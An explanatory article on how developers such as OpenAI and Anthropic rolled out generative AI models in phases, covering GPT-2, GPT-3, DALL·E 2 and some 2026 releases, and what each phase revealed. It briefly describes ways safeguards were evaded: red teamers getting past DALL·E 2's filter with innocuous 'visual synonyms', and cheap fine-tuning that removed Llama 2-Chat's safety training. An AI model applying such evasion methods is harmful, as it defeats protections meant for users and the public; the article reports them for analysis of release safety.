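# Phased public rollouts of generative AI models by their developers, and what they revealed

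## What a phased rollout is and how to read its record

A phased rollout is a release in which access to a product, or to some of its features, widens in steps. Since 2019, developers of generative AI models (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) have released many of their models this way. Typically, a developer gives access to a small group it chooses, watches how they use the model, adjusts some rules and then lets in more people.

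OpenAI began one such rollout on 26 June 2026. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new model went first to about 20 partners that the US government had approved, with broad access to come later. This restricted preview was a phase, a period in which a fixed set of people had a fixed set of features under fixed rules. Opening the model to more customers would be an expansion, and so would adding features or loosening the rules for the same 20 partners.

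In a partner-only release, a developer or a government picks the organisations that may use a model. General availability is the most open phase, in which anyone who accepts the terms, and pays where required, may use the model. OpenAI calls its general policy of releasing early, learning from use and adjusting its safeguards "iterative deployment". Safeguards are the filters, refusals, monitoring and account rules meant to prevent misuse.

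### What developers can phase

A developer can expand a rollout by adding more users, but the kind of user matters too. Twenty security firms and twenty illustrators would use the same model differently and find different faults. A developer can also phase the model itself, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published its language model GPT-2 in increasing sizes. Or it can offer the full model but hold back a feature, such as reading images, editing photographs of faces or copying a voice. It can also phase the products that use the model, for example by offering it first on a chat website and later through an API, which lets other companies' programs send it requests.

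Country, age and price also restrict access, though developers seldom describe these limits as phases. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, meaning what a developer makes available, from access, what people can use in practice. By their figures, a million output tokens (words or parts of words) in early 2025 cost $30 from OpenAI's GPT-4 and $1.10 from the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. A high price may put off some people who want to misuse a model, but it also shuts out students and poorer researchers. A launch for paying subscribers only is therefore a narrow phase of a rollout.

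A developer can release the same model under different rules. In June 2026 Anthropic offered one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company had deliberately made this rerouting cautious, which meant some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. Relaxing the rerouting later would expand the rollout even if Anthropic admitted no new users.

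Developers often change several of these things at once, which makes it harder to tell whether a problem that appears after an expansion comes from the new users, the new feature or the looser rule.

### Hosted access and published weights

Whether a developer can reverse an expansion depends mostly on where the model runs. Under hosted access, the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that turn an input into an output) stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests to those computers. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere.

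After release, a developer that hosts its model can still monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model, as Toh and Jain (2026) set out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded, and whoever holds the copy can also train the safeguards away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

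A developer that hosts its model can roll out a fix to every user at once, while one that has published the weights can only offer an update. Download sites can remove a model, which is a real barrier for casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that motivated people can still find copies hosted elsewhere or stored on private machines.

In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Anthropic could withdraw both models and restore one to selected users because it hosted them. If it had published the weights, it could have shut down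 its own service, but downloaded copies would have stayed in use.

Developers can lose control of hosted models too. Users share passwords and screens, and thieves steal API keys. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples, and this can weaken its safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. Attackers may also steal the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

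Hardware costs can limit who runs a model after its weights are published. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, excluding servers. But anyone who can buy or rent the hardware needs no permission. A developer that plans to publish weights must therefore learn what it wants to beforehand, since it cannot return to a smaller phase afterwards.

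### The gradient of release, and what "staged release" has come to mean

Hosted access and published weights are two parts of a longer scale of release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the system exists | Google's Imagen |
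| Gradual or staged | Use the system, or versions of it, in steps over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into an interface that the developer runs | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model, without some components such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
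| Fully open | Download every component | BigScience's BLOOM |

The further down the table a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study it and the less control the developer has over its risks. Access to a hosted, API or downloadable model may be either public or gated, meaning that the developer approves each user.

Gradual release fits this scale a little awkwardly because it describes a movement between states, while the other five levels each describe a state. Solaiman remarks that GPT-2 might count as downloadable today, and that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 went from hosted access to an API after seven months. Stability AI meant to take its image generator, Stable Diffusion, from hosted access to published weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. It seems more useful to think of a phased rollout as a path, which may run from one level to another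 or, as OpenAI planned for GPT-5.6 Sol, stay at the hosted level while the list of customers grows.

In 2019, OpenAI used "staged release" to mean publishing the weights of a weaker GPT-2 before those of the full model and looking for problems in between. It then moved to offering its main models through an API, where there was no series of downloads to stage, and the phrase came to mean almost any release that began with limited access.

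Later writers use "staged release" in several ways. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a developer that offers API access first and publishes the weights later, if it is confident that the risk is small. The paper lists the gradual admission of users to a hosted model as a separate measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for that gradual admission, to "progressively larger groups". An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) used it for releasing research papers first, then an API, then the weights.

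Confusing these practices matters because they can reveal different things. GPT-2's early phases gave everyone a weaker model, so they could expose unexpected uses but miss a danger that appears only at full size. A partner-only release gives a few people the full model, so it can miss a danger that appears only among a large and varied public. A good result from one practice is therefore weak evidence for the other. "Phased rollout" is the safer general term, with "staged release" kept for GPT-2.

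### Four questions to ask of a case

Rollouts differ so much that it helps to put the same questions to each:

- Who had access in each phase?
- What problems came to light?
- Who found them?
- What preceded the expansion?

The question about access covers how the developer chose users, what it allowed them to do and for how long, as well as how many there were. Solaiman found no standard length for a stage, and judged that substantial research on a system's effects in society generally takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. A ten-day phase can still turn up crude failures, but it leaves little time for such research. A small group may also miss a rare fault by chance.

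Safeguards that block honest requests are a problem, as misuse is, and developers have loosened rules because of them. If a developer doesn't report any problems, there may have been none, nobody may have looked, or the developer may have looked but not published what it found.

Whether a phase deserves credit for revealing a problem depends on who found it. Red teamers, who are invited to make a model misbehave or get round its safeguards, often work before the first phase begins, and the developer could have had what they find then without any phases. Users admitted to a phase may report a fault themselves, or the developer may notice it in its logs if somebody reads them. Outsiders may also find it, whether journalists, academics or, once the model is open to them, the general public.

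Meta released its language model Galactica in 2022 with a public demonstration and withdrew the demonstration within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as the generation of disinformation. When outsiders find a fault soon after a rollout expands, it usually reflects poorly on the previous phase, provided that the earlier users had the feature in question and enough time to use it.

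### Stated triggers and other pressures

Several things often precede an expansion. The stated trigger is the reason the developer gives for expanding, but other things will have been happening at the same time, such as rivals' launches, fundraising, customer demands and government requests.

Penn said that Anthropic was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in the model's safety guardrails, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also noted that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing. We can't tell from the dates whether the filing was the real reason for the release. The sequence would look the same if the filing hastened the release, if the approaching release encouraged the filing, or if both followed from a plan made months earlier. Large AI companies also raise money, sign contracts and face rival products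 so often that some commercial event will precede almost any expansion by a week or two.

The same doubt applies to the safety explanation. When a developer adds a new filter just before an expansion, the expansion may have depended on the filter, or the developer may have already set the date and added the filter in preparation. A criterion published before the phase began, together with the measured result, would be better evidence. A costly delay after a failed test would be stronger still.

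Decisions to restrict access raise the same problem. OpenAI said it phased the release of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model was more capable and because it was uncertain what the model might do in combination with other tools. It also said it was limiting the release at the government's request, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI might well have chosen some kind of phased release anyway, but we cannot tell from these statements how many customers it would have admitted without the request. Commercial motives can favour restriction too. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some analysts saw that spring's limited releases as a way to create hype.

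Competition can give a developer a good reason to expand access, but it can also distort the decision. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that if one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, people with bad intentions can use that one. Restricting access to the other model then protects people less than it did, and its developer may fairly cite this as a reason to expand. But a developer might also make this argument when the rival's model is weaker than its own, so the claim needs a comparison of the two models to support it.

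### Who wrote the record

Developers wrote most of the record themselves. They publish the announcements that open each phase and the system cards, which report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards and usually appear at release. Solaiman and colleagues observe that developers rarely if ever share how they decide on a release. When a model is hosted, outsiders depend even more on the developer's word, because the host owns the logs that would show how often people tried to misuse the model. If the weights are published, anyone with the hardware can test the model without asking.

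Some outside evaluators get a closer look, but only briefly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that no leading company appeared to have given them more than 20 business days. That is the minimum under the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

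A company has good reason to announce a fault along with its fix, but much less reason to describe a fault it could not fix or a phase in which it learned nothing. Published accounts therefore probably make phased rollouts look more effective than they were. They are still useful, but an admission that embarrasses the company deserves more trust than a general assurance. A count of violations is more informative when the developer also reports how many requests or images it checked, because a low count may only mean that it checked few of them. Claims that users, journalists or a public body have tested for themselves deserve the most trust.

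## GPT-2 and GPT-3: the first staged releases, 2019 to 2021

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and could often continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not publish this model because it feared malicious uses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version with a technical paper, and also withheld the training data and training code.

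OpenAI had little direct evidence for these fears. It had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating, and it judged about half of the model's samples on familiar topics to be reasonable. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, conceded in *Import AI 375* (2024) that the company had not run enough experiments to justify listing each misuse. It had warned about impersonation, for example, without testing it, he wrote.

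### Four sizes in nine months

The February announcement contained no release schedule. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and promised only to discuss it again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). From then on, it published larger versions one at a time and shared the unpublished ones with selected researchers.

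| Date (2019) | Largest version anyone could download | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with partners; published sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on the release and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
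| November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for GPT-2's text and a summary of the model's known problems |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of figures appear in accounts of the release.

In May, OpenAI listed the factors behind its decision to publish the second version, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size of the model, how soon others might replicate it, any evidence of misuse, and the demand for beneficial uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and thought many others could already train something similar. It did not say how much misuse would have changed its decision, or how convincing the text would have had to be.

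The August announcement came closer to stating a condition for release. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. Again, it did not specify how serious either would have to be.

### What the studies found

Four research institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors worked on text from versions fine-tuned on a particular subject.

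At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of GPT-2's samples for the test, to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so unselected output might well have scored lower. In August OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

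By November the Cornell team had also asked people to rate the credibility of output from three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain from the last step made it more inclined to publish the full model. This was a reasonable way to judge the November release, but the larger increase, 0.65 points, had come with the version that OpenAI published in August. A developer that compares each version only with the one before can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

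Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. In August it estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s and did worse on fine-tuned models. The detector it built for the November release caught about 95% of the full model's text. When machine-written text is rare, most of what a 95% accurate detector flags is written by people. If 1,000 of a website's 100,000 posts are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it will flag 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 human ones, so about five out of six flags will be wrong. With 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be wrong. OpenAI concluded that a detector could only supplement human judgment and information about where a text came from.

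The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each ideology. Detectors performed poorly on this text, though the researchers thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, but not that any had done so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone. Such a finding from a partner might have stopped the release under OpenAI's August statement, but OpenAI published the full model anyway.

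OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2, and in November it reported no strong evidence of any. It had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. People ran the published versions on their own machines, so OpenAI had no logs to check and would probably have missed a spammer who didn't discuss it publicly.

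Most of what OpenAI learned about risk came from surveys and experiments, some run by partners with private access to the larger models. The public phases gave researchers time for this work and led to useful applications, such as code completion, but revealed little about misuse.

### The case against the delay

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some called the announcement a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists, but not the public, use the full model, and blamed this selective access for alarmist headlines. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but questioned the fanfare. Others defended OpenAI. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that faking text had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media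 for the truth.

Clark told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. By 2024 he agreed with part of the criticism. Clark wrote that all the misuses on the list had occurred, but mostly much later and with far better models, and that they had so far been less significant than he expected. He thought OpenAI had imagined misusers as skilled as itself, whereas widespread abuse required tools that anyone could use. In his view, the most disruptive use was publishing cheap, low-quality text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

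In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* called the GPT-2 release an example of "outsized caution", which it linked to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, rejected this account. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said that no such belief had motivated the release and that OpenAI had published the model incrementally, sharing lessons at each step. The 2019 announcement supports him on the motive, since it discussed spam and fake news and did not mention a sudden jump. His description of the method fits the release from May onwards better than it fits February, when OpenAI had not yet planned further steps.

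A second criticism was that the delay held back defences. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, argued that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output, so withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI had partly addressed this in May. It published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting, which let outsiders train detectors without the full model, and it gave the Texas researchers access to the model itself. When it published the full weights in November, it said one purpose was to help detection, which comes close to accepting Cohen's point.

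Cohen had also helped to replicate GPT-2. In August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of *OpenGPT-2*, their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling did the replication. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard datasets they tested.

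Connor Leahy's attempt to replicate GPT-2 was less successful. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he described training a model of the same size for about a week on Google's specialised chips. He reported in a later *Addendum* that his model performed significantly worse than OpenAI's, though the two were identical in most technical details.

OpenAI said in February that some researchers could already replicate GPT-2, but that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some developers followed OpenAI's example. Grover's creators held back their largest versions, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. But Clark came to suspect that the slow release had provoked more replications than immediate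 publication would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This is impossible to check, since nobody knows how many groups would have trained such a model anyway.

The cost of training also fell quickly, so OpenAI could only have delayed access to comparable models for a limited time by withholding the weights. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a post Willison quotes on his weblog, put the original cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000 and the cost of training a slightly better model at about $73.

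### Why OpenAI finished the schedule

By November 2019 other developers had published language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release, a reason that had little to do with preventing misuse. Anyone who wanted a model of that size had been able to download one since August, so the lack of apparent misuse in the months before November is poor evidence that the delay protected anybody.

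In a submission to the US government on open model weights, OpenAI (2024) said that it had gained the confidence to publish the full GPT-2 model when it did not observe significant misuse. In 2019 it had also cited the small gain in the credibility of the model's output, the benefit to detection research and the value of a test case, so the later explanation makes the decision look more like a response to a successful trial than it was.

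### GPT-3: from phasing sizes to phasing users

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a much more capable model than GPT-2, through an API. This let it admit users in stages instead of releasing progressively larger versions of the model. OpenAI (2020) said it chose an API because selling access would help pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and it could respond to misuse by cutting off access.

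The first phase was a private beta, a trial for invited or approved users, including the companies Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the beta would be free and last two months, but the waitlist for developers stayed in place for 15 months beyond that.

OpenAI vetted developers before they could experiment with GPT-3, then reviewed each application for approval before it went live. In the second review, it asked who the end users were, how the developer would deal with misuse and how open-ended the application was. OpenAI considered an application that let people generate unlimited text from any prompt riskier than one that kept to a single topic, limited the length of outputs or had a person check them.

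This phase revealed more about misuse than the GPT-2 release had. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for disinformation campaigns, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies, which it had either not foreseen or not expected to be so common.

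OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because earlier disinformation campaigns had used long articles written by people. In a pilot study with a small number of customers, the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. None of GPT-2's public phases had tested a specific safeguard and shown it to be ineffective.

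The count of "hundreds" is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say how many users it had checked. It also published the figure in March 2022, more than three months after the waitlist ended, so some cases may date from the open phase. The private beta was also not very small by its end, since tens of thousands of developers were already using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications by March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

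OpenAI described GPT-3's biases in its paper on the model before the beta began. During the beta, critics faulted GPT-3 for racism and for prejudice against particular genders and religions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. OpenAI later admitted that it had filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had first seen GPT-3 as an internal research project. Existing tests often missed the problems OpenAI saw in practice, so it built new measures of toxicity and used them to improve the training data for later models.

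### The end of the waitlist

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI let developers in supported countries sign up without a waitlist. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress with safeguards, citing new versions of the model that followed instructions better, a free content filter, its review of applications and its monitoring for misuse. A few months later it said it had ended the waitlist after gaining confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

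These improvements were real, but the announcement gave no misuse rate and no test results for the filter. When OpenAI launched the API, it had promised to broaden access over time but did not say what it would need to achieve first. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the safeguards had passed a test or OpenAI had just decided they were good enough.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to expand access. From the start, it had described the API as a source of revenue, and Microsoft, which held an exclusive licence to GPT-3, was already building the model into its own products. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, said that much of the value would come from having more developers work on problems they saw around them (Slashdot, *OpenAI's GPT-3 Gets a Little Bit More Open*, 2021). The waitlist had probably lost OpenAI sales. Bakz Awan, who made YouTube videos about GPT-3, said that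 the company had deliberately stunted its growth by withholding the model, and commended it for doing so (Voicebot, *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist*, 2021).

OpenAI tightened some rules on the day it opened access. It banned adult content because its systems could not reliably separate harmful from acceptable uses, and said it would allow some of what it had banned once its filters improved.

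## DALL-E 2: from 200 users to open sign-up, 2022

On 6 April 2022, less than five months after it ended the waitlist for GPT-3, OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022) showed a vintage-style photograph of a corgi that the model made from the words "a corgi on a beach". Users could also upload a picture and ask the model to edit it or make variations. OpenAI said at the time that it was not releasing the model directly to the public but hoped to offer it later for use in other companies' apps (ETCentric, *DALL-E 2 by OpenAI Creates Images Based on Descriptions*, 2022).

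OpenAI hosted DALL-E 2, as it had GPT-3, and widened access over about seven months. Two of the phases began with a change in the rules rather than an increase in users.

| Start of phase (2022) | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Rules and features |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | No commercial use; no sharing of realistic faces |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waitlist | Same rules on faces |
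| 21 June | The same growing group | Users could share realistic faces of people who do not exist |
| 20 July | A million more people from the waitlist, invited over several weeks | Commercial use allowed; users could pay for extra images |
| 19 September | Everyone admitted so far | Users could upload and edit photographs of faces |
| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | No waitlist |
| November | Developers, through an API | Other companies could build the model into their products |

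Accounts of the rollout sometimes disagree about these dates. The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) now puts the first preview in March, the weekly admissions in April and the million invitations in June, each a month too early. The original version of the post (OpenAI, 2022) gave April, May and July, which match OpenAI's dated announcements from the time. The November date for the API follows from Solaiman's count of seven months between hosted access and the API.

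Accounts also differ on the size of the first phase. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) put it at about 400 people, but that figure included OpenAI employees and board members.

The July expansion was much larger than the one before it. At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have admitted about 9,000 between 18 May and 20 July, so a million invitations would have made the group roughly a hundred times larger. The jump was smaller if OpenAI sped up weekly admissions, as it had hoped to. Users made 3 million images in the first six weeks, or about 70,000 a day. By late September, 1.5 million users were making more than 2 million images a day.

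### What OpenAI knew before the first phase

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the company's external red teaming to this launch. OpenAI had made only a preliminary risk assessment for GPT-3.

The red teamers found they could get around the filter on sexual content with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like a forbidden subject. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before deploying the system, but the changes probably did not close the gap completely. Fawzi, in *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter article summarising the risk document that OpenAI published in April, wrote that the weakness remained. In Fawzi's example, which involved violence, the model would not draw a man with blood all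 over his shirt but would draw him covered in ketchup.

The red team tested the model before the rollout. One of its main suggestions, Vox reported, was to give access only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI took the advice.

According to Fawzi, OpenAI's April document also acknowledged that the model drew too many white people, made nurses mostly women and chief executives mostly men, and defaulted to Western customs when it drew weddings, restaurants and homes. Early tests by OpenAI and the red team had shown that the model overly sexualised women and reinforced racial stereotypes, according to a WIRED passage quoted in Screenshot Media's *AI art generator DALL·E mini is spewing awfully racist images from text prompts*.

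One of OpenAI's own safeguards had made the gender bias worse. The company had removed violent and sexual images from its training data, which contained hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. To check the effect, it trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy produced more images of men than of women, while the second produced almost only men. OpenAI found that the filter had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suspected that the full data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filtering classifiers might themselves be biased.

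OpenAI corrected this by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filter had removed most often. If a filter removes half the cat photographs from a collection and three quarters of the dog photographs, counting each remaining dog twice restores the original balance. To set the weights, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one. An image's weight was this probability divided by the probability that it came from the filtered collection, so a probability of 0.8 gave a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. After this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original levels. The bias of the original collection remained, so a request for a chief executive would still tend to produce a man.

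OpenAI also found, through testing, that internal predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes copied their training pictures. It ran 50,000 captions from the training data through a model and found a few hundred true copies. Most were simple graphics that appeared in the data many times with small differences. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data, and a model trained on the rest produced no copies in the same test. Early users would have struggled to find this fault because they could not compare the model's pictures with the training data.

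Brundage, still OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that researchers cannot predict everything and that contact with the real world is valuable. Vox accepted this but argued that OpenAI already knew about many of the problems, so learning more was a weak reason to launch the model even to a limited group. OpenAI did not discover the stereotypes through the early phases, but those phases may have helped it respond to them. In July it said that images flagged by early users had helped it design and evaluate a new safeguard against bias, though it did not say how many images they had flagged or what it had learned from them.

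OpenAI allowed no commercial use of DALL·E 2 for the first three and a half months. This separated research from commerce more clearly than with GPT-3, which companies were already using commercially while scholars tested it for bias. When a Vox reporter asked about that overlap in 2021, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team said that perhaps it should change for future models.

### The misuse rate published in May

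When OpenAI began admitting people from the waitlist, it reported that less than 0.05% of the images its first users had downloaded or shared publicly had been flagged as possible content policy violations (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of these as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. Confirmed violations therefore made up less than 0.015% of the downloaded or shared images, or fewer than 15 in every 100,000.

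Jang gave this rate for images that users had downloaded or shared publicly, and did not say how many of those there were. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) instead multiplied it by all 3 million images that users had created and arrived at about 450 violations. If users had downloaded or shared a tenth of those images, the figures would mean fewer than 45 confirmed violations. The figures don't cover the other images, which a user could still have looked at or captured from the screen.

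The rate also counts only the violations that OpenAI caught. If its systems had flagged one in ten violations, the true rate among downloaded and shared images could have been ten times as high. The rate excludes requests that the text filter blocked, because they produced no image, although those requests would show how often people tried to misuse the model.

In a passage quoted in Centific's *A Solution to DALL·E 2's AI Bias Problem*, OpenAI said that its safety analysts were mostly in the United States and that it selected them partly for their English. They were therefore less able to judge material from other countries, and even from some communities in the US, and might have missed an insult that depended on a local symbol.

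The violation count did not include stereotyped pictures. A user who asked for ten lawyers and got ten white men had broken no rule, so a model could have a very low violation rate and still produce badly biased pictures of people.

The first users' good behaviour was also weak evidence of how a much larger public would behave, because OpenAI had chosen them and they knew it could take away access that many other people wanted. In its report on the May figures, The Decoder said it was difficult to predict how the system would perform when hundreds of thousands of people generated tens of millions of images.

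By September, OpenAI could measure misuse much better, because users were making 2 million images a day. If they had downloaded or shared all of them, the May rate would have meant up to 300 confirmed violations a day, enough to show within a week or two which rules people broke most often. But OpenAI gave no new rate when it announced the July and September expansions.

### The rules on faces

Several red teamers had advised OpenAI to release DALL·E 2 without the ability to generate faces. WIRED learned this by talking to roughly half of the red team, according to Screenshot Media. Realistic faces made the model more useful for deception, and many of its stereotypes concerned the kinds of people it drew.

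OpenAI chose a weaker restriction, letting the first users generate faces but asking them not to share photorealistic images that included any. Jang wrote only of sharing, though some press reports described a block on generating faces. She said OpenAI believed the request had been effective in limiting potential harm and that it would still apply to the people now joining from the waitlist. She didn't say how many users had ignored it. Such a request depends on goodwill, which OpenAI could more safely expect from 200 trusted users than from a million people it didn't know.

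On 21 June OpenAI told users by email that they could now share realistic faces. It attributed the change to two new safety measures against deceptive content, Vice reported. These were probably the measures OpenAI described in July, when it said the system rejected both uploaded images containing realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of public figures.

Under the new rules, users could now publish invented faces, but they could no longer upload and edit photographs of real people. An earlier test version had allowed such uploads, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces*. OpenAI had replaced a request to users with technical blocks, which made more sense for a group that was growing every week.

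Blocking public figures did not prevent every deceptive use of a face. The Decoder gave the example of a fictional child in a war zone, whose picture could mislead people. OpenAI's content policy probably prohibited such a picture as deception, but a filter for celebrities and politicians would not catch it.

The ban on uploading faces lasted until 19 September. In an email reproduced in Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022), OpenAI said that many users had missed being able to try on outfits and hairstyles or change the backgrounds of family photographs. A reconstructive surgeon had used the model to help patients visualise results, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. The early phases had shown OpenAI how its safeguard limited honest users, which it could hardly have learned from 23 people who were looking for flaws.

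In the same email, OpenAI said it had improved its filters against sexual, political and violent content, reduced false alarms and built new ways to detect and respond to misuse. It gave no test results. Users still needed the consent of anyone whose picture they uploaded, but OpenAI could not tell from a photograph alone whether the person in it had agreed. It presumably had to rely on the user's word, on its filters and on catching abuse afterwards.

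### Adding words to prompts

Shortly before the July expansion, OpenAI introduced a technique to make the people in DALL·E 2's images more diverse. It applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as "firefighter" does. OpenAI said that in its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

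OpenAI did not publish the two percentages behind this ratio, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If 12 times as many users noticed diversity afterwards, at most about 8% can have noticed it before, because the later share cannot exceed 100%. The share could have risen from 8% to 96%, or only from 1% to 12%. OpenAI also did not say how many users took part or which prompts they saw.

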